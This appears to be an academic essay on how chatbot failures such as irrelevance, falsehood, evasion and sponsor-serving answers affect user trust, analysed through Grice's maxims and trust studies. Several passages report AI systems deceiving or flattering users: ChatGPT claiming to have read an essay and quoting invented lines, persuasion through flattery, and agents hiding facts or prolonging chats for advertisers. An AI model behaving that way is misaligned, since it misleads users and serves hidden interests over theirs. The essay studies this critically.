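Companies already sell advertising in AI products. Maier and colleagues report that Google extended advertisements in AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results, to desktop computers in May 2025 and to 11 more countries by that December. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks the trial was reportedly earning money at a rate of about 100 million dollars a year.

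These facts don't show whether sponsors influence what the models write. An advertisement in a marked box beside an answer doesn't change the answer, and the user can ignore it. The experiments tested a more worrying case, in which the answer itself serves the sponsor's interest. Ordinary tests of a chatbot's ability would hardly reveal this, since *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling models to work advertisements into their replies lowered their scores on some standard tests by only about 2 per cent.

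A company that sells advertising may also gain when a conversation goes on longer than the user needs. None of Wu and colleagues' seven situations covers this directly, but the Cooperative Principle helps separate the harmless cases from the others. If the chatbot tells the airline's customer about the deadline and the fee, then asks, "Shall I cancel the ticket for you?", it is serving the purpose she came with. If it asks whether she would like to hear about five cities that are lovely in autumn, it is proposing a new purpose. People often do this, and she can decline. In casual chat, the user may even want the conversation to continue.

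The clearest breach would be to withhold information so that a customer has to write again, for example by giving her the deadline now and saving the fee for the next message. Counting messages wouldn't reveal this, because good clarifying questions also make conversations longer. A better test would give two versions of a chatbot the same customer problems, reward only one version for long conversations, and compare how many messages customers needed to get everything they came for.

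## How much trust does each failure cost, and can it be regained?

A customer who has to ask the chatbot twice about a fee may be irritated but trust it no less. Another customer, who learns the next morning that she could have had her 350 dollars back, may say she will never rely on the chatbot again, then use it the following week because the call centre has a forty-minute queue. Whether she has stopped trusting it depends on whether we measure trust by what she says or by what she does.

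### How researchers measure trust

Researchers most often measure trust with a questionnaire. Følstad, Law and van As (2024), in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, asked people to rate from 1 to 7 whether they felt they could depend on, rely on and count on a bank's chatbot. They asked about each task right after it, and about the chatbot in general at the end. Other researchers have people rate single replies, which is quick but mixes trust with satisfaction and annoyance.

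Researchers can also observe behaviour, such as whether people follow a system's advice or leave. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites research in which refusals and clumsy recovery from errors led users to abandon their conversations. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) examines both how far people agree with statements such as "The system is deceptive" and how they copy and paste.

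These measures can give different results, even within one questionnaire. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people whether several kinds of chatbot mistake would make them angry, whether they would stop using the chatbot, and whether they would trust its next answer. The three answers fitted together poorly. For factual errors, Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when questions measure the same thing, was only 0.59, but it rose to 0.80 without the question about the next answer. So people can doubt what a chatbot will tell them next without being angry or giving it up.

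People can also follow advice they distrust, as some participants did in the pilot for *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbots that advise on cybersecurity. Another participant said that once their trust was "shattered" they did not trust the chatbot at all. A pilot can't establish how common either reaction is, but someone who knows little about antivirus software may follow doubtful advice because they have nothing better to go on.

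### What Alexa users noticed

Panfili and colleagues had people rate Alexa's replies one at a time. The 23 participants lived around Seattle, had an Alexa device at home and used it at least a few times a week. In autumn 2019, each spent about an hour in the laboratory talking to an Echo Dot speaker, following on-screen prompts that the researchers had designed to produce both successes and failures. After each reply, the participant pressed a key from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and a researcher in the room often asked why. One participant refused to give anything lower than a 3.

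The participants rated 1,913 of their 2,279 exchanges. The researchers then went through the recordings and labelled the replies that might have broken a maxim.

| Maxim broken | Number of labels | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | 471 | 2.86 |
| Manner | 109 | 3.56 |
| Quantity | 135 | 4.15 |
| Quality | 7 | 4.71 |

These 722 labels amount to 32 per cent of all exchanges, or 38 per cent of rated ones, although the paper reports about 40 per cent. The share of faulty exchanges may be even lower, because one exchange could receive several labels.

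Users gave low ratings to irrelevant answers but did not notice false ones. When one participant asked what language people speak in Monte Carlo, Alexa talked about a place in Portugal and received a rating of 2. Another participant asked for the highest point in the Seattle area. Alexa said the highest point in Seattle was Mount Rainier, which is about three hours' drive away, and received a 5.

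A third participant asked about the weather in Mordor, not knowing that it is a fictional place in *The Lord of the Rings*. Alexa misheard and gave the weather for Vidor, Texas. "I'm gonna say she's right," the participant said, and gave the answer a 5. Alexa had also answered about the wrong place in the Monte Carlo case, but the ratings differed because only the Monte Carlo user could tell that the answer was wrong.

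The most trusting participant wanted to know who had hit the most home runs for the Seattle Mariners baseball team. Alexa first told her when the next game would start, which she rated 1. It then said it wasn't sure (3), and then gave her the team's total for the season and asked whether that answered her question (4). After these three failed searches, she still trusted Alexa and wrongly concluded that "maybe that stat's not out there in the universe".

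Panfili and colleagues suggest that people treat Alexa as a window onto the internet. This would explain why one user took its failures as evidence that a record did not exist, and might also explain why participants tolerated far more detail than they would want from a person. Alexa got a 5 for reading out the whole first paragraph of Wikipedia's article on astronomy, and a 4 for listing Paris restaurants with their distances from Seattle to a tenth of a mile. Too little information bothered participants more. One who asked about different kinds of bananas heard only about red bananas, and gave the reply a 2.

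The figure for Quality is based on only seven replies. If participants rated all seven, they must have given five 5s and two 4s. The researchers could also label only the falsehoods they recognised. Relation has plenty of ratings, and its average is significantly lower than those for Quantity and Manner, but the tests treat the ratings as independent even though they all came from the same 23 people. The paper gives no average for replies without a fault, so we can't work out how many points any breach lowered the rating by.

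### Slower replies and suspicions of a machine

Irrelevance also stands out when researchers time people's reactions. Jacquet, Baratgin and Jamet (2019), in *Cooperation in Online Conversations*, had 86 people chat by text with two partners, both called Andrew, and guess which one was a machine. Neither was. The same student played both parts, and in the "machine" part he broke one maxim as often as he could:

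- **Quantity.** He said too little. If someone asked whether he had pets, he might answer "Maybe. Do you?"
- **Relation.** He ignored everything said earlier. If someone told him they had two children, he might reply "Cool. Do you like games?"
- **Manner.** He put his clauses in random order, as in "Probably getting some sleep and then watching TV. Not much."

Long messages take longer to read and answer, so the researchers used the conversations with the "human" Andrew to predict a normal delay. If Andrew's message has m characters and the participant's reply has r, the predicted delay in seconds is

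9.2 + 0.15m + 0.36r − 0.0004mr

For a message of 40 characters and a reply of 50, this comes to 32.4 seconds. A participant who took 40 seconds would have an extra delay of 7.6 seconds, which is the average after a breach of Relation.

| Maxim broken in Andrew's message | Average extra delay | Participants who identified the "machine" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 seconds | |
| Quantity | 0.9 seconds | 17 of 30 |
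| Manner | 2.7 seconds | 18 of 29 |
| Relation | 7.6 seconds | 20 of 27 |

Breaches of Relation were the only ones that clearly delayed participants' replies compared with an ordinary message, and the only ones for which participants as a whole identified the "machine" clearly more often than chance. They may have spent the extra seconds looking for an implied meaning, as Grice's listener would, or just thinking of something to say after an abrupt change of subject. Saying too little did not make Andrew seem artificial, perhaps because bored or rude people do it too.

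The experiment did not measure trust, and people may trust a partner that is obviously a machine. It also left out Quality, because earlier research had given no reason to think that false statements make a partner seem less human. Participants would not have been able to tell a false answer about pets from a true one.

### When a chatbot fails to understand

Users can easily tell when a chatbot can't understand a request. *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots* (Law, Følstad and van As, 2022) cites case reports in which customer service chatbots misread between 14 and 28 per cent of messages and gave no help in 16 to 25 per cent of conversations. Those chatbots matched each message to a list of known requests, so the figures may not apply to newer systems built on language models.

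Law and colleagues had 251 people use a fictional bank's chatbot to look up a loan rate, ask how to apply for a loan and book an appointment with an adviser. For some of them, the chatbot didn't understand the second request and asked them to rephrase it, then either understood or gave up. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7. It combines the results for a friendly chatbot with a human face, called Robin, and a plainer one.

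| Second request | Trust on first task | Trust on second task | Trust on third task | Trust in the chatbot overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood at once | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Understood after rewording | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Never understood | 5.5 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |

A misunderstanding lowered overall trust by about 0.3 points when the chatbot repaired it, too little to distinguish from chance. An unrepaired one lowered it by more than one and a half points. Robin's face and manner raised trust somewhat on the first task, but made no significant difference on the second or third.

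In the 2024 study, Følstad and colleagues varied when the chatbot failed. Their 257 British participants each brought three requests to a similar chatbot, which failed on the first, the second, the third or none. Some participants had routine requests, such as how to schedule automatic payments, while others had riskier ones, such as what to do about an unfamiliar transaction. When the chatbot failed on a riskier request, it asked whether the customer meant "make a transaction", then asked the customer to reword the request, and then said that it couldn't help.

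| Request that failed | Overall trust, riskier requests | Overall trust, routine requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| First | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Second | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Third | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Everyone in the last three rows got two good answers and one failure, yet their trust differed by up to a point depending on when the failure came. People whose first request failed had two successes afterwards to restore their confidence, while those whose last request failed rated the chatbot right after the failure. Chatbots that fail late would therefore score lowest in a survey sent at the end of every conversation, even if they fail no more often than others.

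Trust in the chatbot for the task at hand fell to between 1.0 and 1.2 when it failed, and returned to between 5.0 and 6.1 when it handled the next request. Følstad and colleagues call this a bounce-back effect. But the second score is for a different request, and a customer could reasonably trust the chatbot with insurance questions yet never ask it about fraud again. The researchers did not ask whether someone it had failed to help with a suspicious transaction would bring it another one.

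The failure did not reduce trust significantly more when the request was riskier. This is surprising, because when 63 other people rated 60 banking tasks for the same project, they were much less willing to use a chatbot for the risky ones. Perhaps risk affects whether people choose to use a chatbot more than it affects how they judge it afterwards. Or participants may not have worried much about a transaction in an imaginary account.

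### When the user learns that an answer was false

A false answer reduces trust only once the user finds out or begins to suspect. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, controlled when that happened. Their participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, always wrong or right half the time. The fifth tested whether people still listened to it.

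When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, models with a perfect record persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, while models that had always been wrong did so 21 per cent of the time. Trust was mostly high at the start and fell when a model turned out to be wrong, rather than building slowly as a model proved right. In the first experiment, with 123 students, a model that had been wrong half the time was not clearly more persuasive than one that had been wrong every time, although the groups were small.

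Participants learned from the correct answer that the model was wrong, but not why. They might have thought it was lying or bad at physics. The experiment therefore measured how much trust fell when participants discovered that advice was false, not when they discovered a lie. If trusting someone means holding them to a commitment, a lie should reduce trust more than an honest error with the same content.

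Ashktorab and colleagues came closer to comparing kinds of falsehood. Participants read conversations in which a chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation, invented a reference to a research article, or suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who had said she liked solving problems. Participants' ratings of how angry they would be and whether they would stop using the chatbot did not differ significantly between the three mistakes. But they were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong time than after the invented article or the biased suggestion.

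Confusing a time zone looks like a single slip, while inventing an article suggests that the chatbot will produce a source whether or not one exists, which is a good reason to doubt its next source too. But each kind of mistake appeared in only one story, so the difference in trust may partly reflect how people feel about reservations and research.

In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 per cent of respondents said that their experience of false answers from language models had left their trust unchanged, 20 per cent reported a small loss of trust and 31 per cent a large one. Some of those reporting a large loss had never heard of the problem and probably lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example. Unchanged trust may still be low, since someone who never believed a chatbot on important matters has little trust to lose.

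### Apologies, explanations and promises

After its error is discovered, a system can try to regain the user's trust by apologizing. Ashktorab and colleagues compared three kinds of apology: a bare "I'm sorry", an apology with an explanation, and an apology that focused on the harm to the user. In each case, the chatbot also successfully corrected its error. People generally preferred the explanation, but after the biased career advice they preferred the chatbot to acknowledge the harm, and after the invented article they had no clear preference.

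The chatbot explained the invented article by saying that it relied on patterns in its training data "without real-time verification", then offered another article. A careful reader would take this as a reason to check the new article too, so the honest explanation might lower trust. We can't tell from the experiment whether it did, because it measured which apology people liked better and had no version without an apology.

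Most experiments on regaining trust have used robots. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews several of them and concludes that an explanation combined with an apology is among the most effective remedies. In one experiment, a promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. In another, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its first failure.

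According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring trust as failures add up, and denying a mistake can be worse than doing nothing about it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for all four responses, and an experiment in which none of them fully restored trust. The robot in that experiment kept failing, though, so trust may not have had time to recover.

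These experiments had conflicting results on whether a robot should take the blame. *WSM-Aware HRI* describes accepting responsibility in an apology as a reliable choice for a robot. But *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation experiment in which blaming outside circumstances worked best and admitting a lack of integrity worked worst. A study cited by Ashktorab and colleagues may explain part of the conflict. It found that humanlike systems regained more trust when they blamed themselves, while machinelike systems regained more when they blamed their surroundings.

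Even so, a system should not simply give whichever explanation restores the most trust. If the airline's chatbot blames the booking system for an answer it never looked up, it breaches Quality a second time, and the customer may well trust it more without having any better reason to.

Promises raise a similar problem. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives examples of what a delivery robot might say after a mistake. In one, the robot apologises and promises to make sure it doesn't happen again. In another, it explains that a smudge on its cameras caused the mistake and that a staff member has cleaned the lens. This explanation gives the user evidence that the next delivery will go better. A chatbot that says "It won't happen again" can't usually offer such evidence, because it can't retrain itself and may not remember the conversation tomorrow.

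The best remedy may also depend on the person. In *Trust Repair Strategies in Conversational Search*, Omodara (2025) trained a program to predict from personality scores whether an apology, compensation or an explanation would work best for users of a financial chatbot. The program was right 73.4 per cent of the time. Omodara also found that empathy and personalised replies protected trust against minor failures.

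Fixing the mistake seems to matter more than any of this wording. In the banking experiment by Law and colleagues, the chatbot that eventually understood the request kept most of its users' trust, while the one that apologised and gave up did not. In *Oops, I Did It Again*, robots that corrected their own mistakes without waiting for permission also regained more trust than robots that waited. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* similarly found that people trusted a chatbot more when it corrected its own misinformation than when another source did.

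### Comparing the failures

The closest available measurements for each failure come from very different experiments.

| Failure | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood, not noticed | Ratings of single replies (Panfili and colleagues) | 4.71 out of 5 |
| Falsehood, discovered | How often the system still persuaded people (Jones and colleagues) | 21%, against 67% for a system that had been right |
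| Evasion, not noticed | Ratings of single replies (Zheng and colleagues) | Better than any open refusal |
| Open refusal | Satisfaction, and overall view of the system (Nahar and colleagues) | Lower satisfaction, but much the same overall view |
| Failure to understand | Overall trust from 1 to 7 (Law and colleagues) | Down 0.3 if repaired, more than 1.5 if not |
| Irrelevant reply | Ratings of single replies (Panfili and colleagues) | 2.86 out of 5 |
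| Needless correction | Nothing directly | Unknown |

We can't rank the failures from these figures, because a rating of 2.86 for one of Alexa's replies and a loss of one and a half points for a whole chatbot are on different scales and concern different things. It is safer to compare failures within a study, such as irrelevant and overly brief replies from Alexa, or a wrong time and an invented article.

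Evasion is the hardest failure to rank by how much it damages trust, because the people who rated vague replies never learned what the replies left out. A customer who found out that the chatbot had the information about her refund all along might react as she would to a lie.

The nearest evidence on needless correction comes from automated warning systems. Følstad and colleagues cite a study in which false alarms damaged trust more than missed dangers did. A needless correction is a kind of false alarm, so if the result carries over to conversation, a chatbot that challenges correct claims will lose more trust than one that lets wrong claims pass. Chatbot owners would then be tempted to make their systems agree too readily.

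### Trust that survives a failure

A failure that doesn't reduce trust may be worse for the user than one that does. The driver who walks to an empty garage at least learns not to ask the same stranger again. If he never finds out that he was misled, he trusts the stranger more than the stranger's record justifies.

Jones and colleagues produced misplaced trust by not showing participants the correct answers. Under this condition, models that had always been wrong persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, and models that had always been right 38 per cent. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. After four conversations, people had learned nothing useful about which model to believe. They had little knowledge of their own to check the models against, because the questions were hard. An earlier group of students had got only 47 per cent of them right, which is about chance.

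Feedback solved this problem, but a perfect record made a model more persuasive even when it went on to argue for a false answer. In one conversation, a model that had been right four times talked a participant out of a correct answer. The participant's trust was reasonable given the record, but the record could not guarantee that the fifth answer would be right. In another of the experiments, language models persuaded people 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for human advisers, and the models' accuracy didn't explain this advantage. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

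Outside the laboratory, feedback often comes late or not at all. The airline's customer may see the charge on her next bank statement, but someone who gets a wrong answer about history from a chatbot may never find out. One alternative is to show users how the system arrived at its reply. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in conversations where the system and the user had partly different goals. In two scenarios the system was a hiring manager negotiating with a job candidate. In the other three it had an incentive to hide something, for example as a sales agent that could gain by not mentioning that a product was unsuitable.

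The researchers ran 2,000 conversations in which a language model played both sides, and then put 290 real people in the user's place. They varied the system's warmth, expertise and other traits, including whether it occasionally showed the user its private reasoning, which they call transparency. The two sets of results often disagreed:

- In the simulated job negotiations, the user's personality had the largest effects. With real people, the system's traits mattered more, especially transparency. Only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on agreeableness, however, so the study had little chance of detecting what that trait does.
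- In the sales scenario, transparency lowered the system's truthfulness in simulated conversations and raised it in conversations with real people, as judged by another language model. But the real users themselves rated the transparent system as less truthful.

Users also rated the transparent system less truthful in the job negotiations and in a scenario about travel restrictions. Cohen and colleagues warn that transparency can damage trust by exposing conflicting goals. That may be the right result when a sales agent has something to hide, because a customer who reads that the agent is weighing its commission against her needs has learned something true and should be more careful. The ratings from the model that judged the conversations did not show this loss of trust, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the main effect on users.

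These results are tentative. Each scenario had only 58 participants, divided among several versions of the system, and the method of analysis gives no significance test for individual effects.

How much work the user has to do to discover a failure also matters. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants saw the correct answer without having to look for it. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the airline's real policy, but Jake Moffatt still relied on what the chatbot said. To help customers catch such mistakes in time, an airline could have its booking system, rather than the chatbot, display the fare rule and the deadline next to every reply about refunds.

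## Do principles made for human speakers apply to a machine?

Grice was writing about people, and the explanations of the airline chatbot's failures so far all rely on his account of how people understand one another. Someone could object that a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions to understand, that trust applies only to people and a chatbot is a tool, or that the maxims don't describe even human conversation very well. They could also object that nobody has settled a chatbot's role in a conversation, so nobody can say what cooperation would require of it.

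### Does a chatbot mean anything?

For Grice, an implicature is part of what a speaker means, which depends on what the speaker intends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to implicate something is to express a belief in a particular way. Bianchi (2013) argues in *Writing letters in the age of Grice* that an inference the speaker did not intend is not an implicature. If chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, a chatbot that writes "Our cheapest tickets are non-refundable" implicates nothing, even if the customer concludes that more expensive tickets are refundable.

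*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the objection further and denies that a language model's sentences mean anything. If Sita says that someone hit the boy with the briefcase, only her intention seems to settle whether the briefcase was the weapon or belonged to the boy. If a chatbot without intentions wrote the same words, nothing would determine which reading was correct.

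In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) give good reasons to doubt that chatbots have the intentions Grice requires of speakers. Preference training rewards replies as pieces of text and isn't guaranteed to favour a particular message consistently. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that she thinks it's P. A model might write "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, just because replies containing "yes" score well. Grice also requires the speaker to intend to change the listener's mind partly through the listener's recognition of that intention, which takes more than a wish to inform.

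Stone and Stojnić nevertheless think that chatbots produce meaningful sentences, because words have public meanings that don't depend on what the speaker has in mind. They imagine a doctor who points at a hospital room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." His watch has stopped, and the patient he is thinking of has moved to another room. A nurse who treats the wrong woman at the wrong time can still claim to have followed his instructions.

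Critics who call a chatbot's statements false also rely on these public meanings, because a statement can be false only if it means something. In 2025, for example, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It falsely told her it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written.

But the airline's customer thinks that her own ticket is one of the cheapest because she assumes the chatbot is cooperating, not because of public meanings. The stranded driver could not see B's intentions either and relied on the same assumption. The last step of his reasoning, that B intends him to reach the conclusion, may be false if the speaker is a chatbot, but the customer is still misled.

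Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who prefer not to attribute minds to these systems, give an example of how much the listener contributes to meaning. A user upset about politics asks what to do, and the system suggests doing whatever makes the user feel better. Taken literally, that includes bullying colleagues. The user will take it to mean something like calling a friend, because she assumes the advice is reasonable.

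If we reserve the word "implicature" for speakers with intentions, we can say instead that the chatbot's reply invites an inference, and the explanation of the refund case stays the same. Intentions matter more when we want to blame someone, and sometimes a person has them even if the machine does not. The designers of the Danish booking line planned what it would say, so they could use its words to say what they meant. Nobody plans a language model's sentences in this way, but an airline that tells its chatbot to keep refunds down has an intention even if it never sees the reply.

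This defence works only if people assume that machines cooperate. A customer who thought that chatbots strung words together at random would infer nothing from an irrelevant reply. *Speaker effects in language comprehension* (2024), a research review, notes that people often treat artificial systems as if they were human, but that researchers have paid limited attention to how people understand what these systems say. The Alexa user who concluded from a few failed searches that a baseball record did not exist evidently assumed that Alexa was cooperating.

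### Can anyone trust a tool?

Trust differs from mere reliance in that it can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add that trusting someone is a way of treating them as a person. Their account defines honesty by the reasons honesty gives for trust, so it applies only to something we can appropriately treat as a person.

They use this to criticise a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, who want to make a powerful system safe by making it honest. The system, called Scientist AI, would also have no agency, so it would make predictions but pursue no goals of its own. But a person must at least be an agent. If Bengio's team succeeded in removing agency, the system could be neither honest nor dishonest, and their safety argument could not depend on its honesty.

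Nejati-Mehr and colleagues suggest that Bengio's team argue instead that the system is reliable. A calculator is reliable if it gives the right result for whatever we enter, and Scientist AI would be reliable if it gave the probabilities that follow from its data and starting assumptions. Anthropic describes its model Claude as having a character, which at least fits with calling it honest. The philosophers take no position on whether Claude or any other AI system could be a person.

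Even if this argument succeeds, it is a stronger objection to calling a machine "honest" than to applying the maxims to it. People can complain that a railway timetable gives too little information or is out of date without treating it as a person. The airline's customer also loses the same 350 dollars whether she was betrayed or merely let down.

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations that is strong enough for the situation in which trustworthiness is being judged. They reject the view that it requires a particular psychology. A machine's obligations come from its functions, which have two sources: what its designers intended and the history that explains why things of its kind continue to exist. Hearts, for example, continue to exist because they pump blood, and knives because they cut.

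Where a system's design and history conflict, the history takes priority. Suppose a cancer-diagnosis system's design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works as designed, but it isn't trustworthy, since diagnostic systems continue to exist partly because they find tumours. Simion and Kelp apply the same reasoning to conversation. The practice of telling people things has survived because it gives listeners knowledge, so it malfunctions when speakers say things they don't know. This is close to Grice's maxim of Quality but doesn't require goodwill from the speaker.

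Simion and Kelp also criticise Katherine Hawley's account of trustworthiness, on which people can be trustworthy by avoiding commitments they might not keep. They object that a self-driving car that never agreed to take anyone anywhere would then count as trustworthy. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, who adopt Hawley's account of trust, doubt that a tool can have commitments or obligations of the relevant kind, but they concede that if Simion and Kelp are right, the concept of honesty could apply to Scientist AI after all.

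The refund case raises another problem for the appeal to function. A chatbot's function depends on the benefit that explains why chatbots of its kind survive, but the airline and its customers benefit from different things. The customer would say that airline chatbots exist because they answer questions, while the airline's accountants might say that they exist because they cost less than staff, and that a chatbot that discourages refunds does its job especially well.

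*Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a response to Simion and Kelp, argues that the technology must be reliable and the people involved must be trustworthy. This division fits the Air Canada case, where the tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. A customer could rely on the chatbot while trusting the airline, and feel betrayed by the airline if it had told the chatbot to mislead her. The division works less well for someone who confides in a general assistant every evening and hardly thinks about the company behind it.

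### Are the maxims good rules even for people?

Grice admitted that his maxim "Be relevant" was vague. Schwellenbach points out that "relevant" can mean important, which people judge differently, or connected to something, which is easier to check. She adopts the second meaning and counts a connection to the surroundings as well as to the conversation. If A asks B how his paper is going and a colleague falls off a chair, B can reply "These seats are incredible" without breaking the maxim. A chatbot that receives only text would miss the fall, so it may lack information that determines what is relevant.

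Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson went further and replaced Grice's maxims with a single principle of relevance. In their theory, a remark is more relevant the more it usefully changes what the listener thinks and the less effort it takes to process. Listeners look for an interpretation that is worth the effort. The remark about the cheapest tickets is worth the customer's attention only if hers is one of them, so she reaches the same false conclusion as she would by Grice's reasoning. Wilson and Sperber even treat the expectation that speakers tell the truth as a by-product of the expectation of relevance.

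Schwellenbach agrees with the linguist Stephen Levinson that one principle can't explain the full variety of inferences people draw. A remark's truth doesn't determine its relevance. Even if Sperber and Wilson are right about what happens in the listener's mind, a developer would still have reason to keep the maxims separate, because a chatbot with an outdated fare table needs a different repair from one that keeps changing the subject.

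Grice's expectations may also not be universal. The anthropologist Elinor Keenan reported in 1976 that Malagasy speakers in a village in Madagascar regularly gave less information than they had. A woman who knew where her mother was might say "She is either at home or at the market", and her neighbours would not take this to mean that she was unsure. People held back because new information was scarce and gave prestige to whoever had it, and because they were wary of committing themselves to a statement that might cause trouble.

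This counts against a universal maxim of Quantity, but much less against Grice's explanation of how people infer meaning. The neighbours also reason from what they expect of a speaker, but their expectations differ, so they reach a different conclusion. A customer with their expectations might not conclude from "Refunds depend on the ticket type" that the chatbot lacked the answer.

The variation creates a practical problem for a chatbot that serves people in many countries. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel restrict their analysis to English and English-speaking philosophy, and leave open how far it applies elsewhere. For such a chatbot, an explicit statement such as "I'm not allowed to discuss refunds" is probably safer than a hint because it depends less on the user's expectations.

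Conversations between unequals pose a different difficulty. The linguist Sandra Harris examined such conversations in 1995, including some in courts and police interviews. One side asks most of the questions and largely decides what counts as an answer, while the other may have good reason not to help. It is hard to say what "the accepted purpose" of a police interview is when the suspect and the officer want opposite things.

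Schwellenbach gives an example from the linguist Jenny Thomas, who taught at a university in Russia. One semester started six weeks late because the students were away harvesting potatoes. The rector still criticised each teacher for failing to meet the semester's target, and each solemnly accepted the criticism and promised to do better. Thomas politely said she didn't think she was to blame, and people were appalled.

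To account for cases like the rector's meeting, where people expected conformity more than truth, Schwellenbach adds a principle of social conformity to revised versions of Grice's four maxims. It says that speakers should adapt what they say to the culture, the style of the occasion and the person they are addressing. She also writes all five principles as expectations instead of commands.

That may accurately describe the meeting, but it would be a bad instruction for a chatbot. A system that put social conformity first would apologise to the rector along with everyone else, and tell a user who expected praise that her business plan was brilliant. Developers have to decide which human expectations a machine should meet, since it shouldn't necessarily meet all of them.

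Expectations can also change through experience. Schwellenbach describes habituation in conversations full of irony, where listeners gradually stop expecting literal truth but still notice an abrupt change of subject. Something similar could happen to people who often get false answers from chatbots. They would be harder to mislead, but they might also stop believing true answers.

The airline and its customer are unequal too, since the airline knows the rules and controls what its chatbot may discuss. The maxims are still useful if we specify whose purpose we are judging by. The offer of extra legroom is irrelevant to the customer's purpose but may be directly relevant to the airline's. She is misled because she assumes the airline shares her purpose.

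### What role is the chatbot playing?

Under the Cooperative Principle, what a speaker should contribute depends on the purpose of the exchange, so the same sentence can be cooperative in one conversation and not in another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that different kinds of talk, such as scientific discussion, democratic debate and creative exchange, call for different ideals. For example, if someone said "This river has never flooded" in a scientific discussion, scientists would expect records to support it. At a town meeting about a flood barrier, the speaker should also listen to residents who remember their kitchens flooding. In a novel, the sentence can be false without misleading anyone.

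Some replies cannot be true or false, so they can't be judged by checking facts. If a medical chatbot writes "Seek out therapy immediately", Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would judge the advice by whether it serves an end that the user has reason to pursue.

A speaker's role also affects what counts as honest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe a teacher who believes in creationism but teaches evolution, as her job requires. She is not being dishonest, because her pupils are there to learn the science rather than her opinions. She would be dishonest if she gave the same account to a friend who wanted to know what she believed. A lawyer who keeps quiet in court about facts that could harm her client is not being dishonest either, as long as she doesn't mislead the court.

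Their most serious example is based on a case in Belgium, where a man who was anxious about climate change died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Suppose someone asks whether ending their life would reduce their carbon emissions. A professor in an ethics seminar might discuss this as part of an argument about individual responsibility. A friend might wonder why the person was asking and talk about that instead. A therapist might decline to answer, because the conversation is meant to help the patient.

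Nobody has settled which of these roles a general chatbot has. Bengio's team wants something closer to a calculator, and OpenAI describes an agentic tool, which can carry out tasks for its user. Anthropic compares Claude to a "brilliant friend" with the knowledge of a doctor, a lawyer and a financial adviser. If Claude is supposed to switch between these roles, someone has to decide when. If "friend with expert knowledge" is a single new role, people have not yet worked out what to expect from it. Users add to the uncertainty by treating the same system as a research assistant, a therapist and a romantic partner, sometimes without saying which.

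This is much less of a problem for the airline's chatbot, which is there to help customers with their bookings. For a general assistant, the purpose can become clear during the conversation, as Grice allowed. The system can also ask about it. If someone mentions suicide in what might be an ethics essay, the system could ask directly whether they are thinking about suicide themselves.

If the purpose is still unclear, the harm a mistake could do is a better guide than a guess about roles. Mistaking a philosophy student for someone in danger may annoy the student and waste a few minutes, but the opposite mistake could contribute to a death. The system should therefore respond to the possible danger first, even if the user is more likely to be a student.

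### Do people and ChatGPT adapt to each other?

We can also compare conversations with chatbots to conversations between people. Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, did this with 15,881 conversations between people and ChatGPT and 10,784 between pairs of people. They looked at accommodation, which is how far speakers adapt to each other's way of talking. They compared each turn with the one before it in four ways, scored each comparison from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores:

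accommodation = (shared vocabulary + similar grammar words + similar rapport markers + similar emotional tone) / 4

Vocabulary is the easiest part to work out by hand. One speaker asks, "Do you like superhero movies?" and the other replies, "Yes, I do like superhero movies. Do you like Marvel?" Of the eight different words used, five appear in both turns, so the score is 5/8, or about 0.63. Grammar words are small words such as "the" and "of". Rapport markers include hedges, thanks, apologies and "please".

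Mitiaeva and Xiao then tested which features of a turn predicted accommodation in the next turn. One feature, softening, covers hedges, apologies, thanks and indirect requests. Another, which they call agency, covers ways of giving the other party room to shape the exchange, as in "Should I call someone for you?" For each feature, the last two columns of the table show how a score of 0.400 would change if one more word in every 20 were a marker of that feature.

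| Feature | Coefficient between people | Coefficient when ChatGPT used it | New score between people | New score with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softening | 0.303 | −0.470 | 0.404 | 0.394 |
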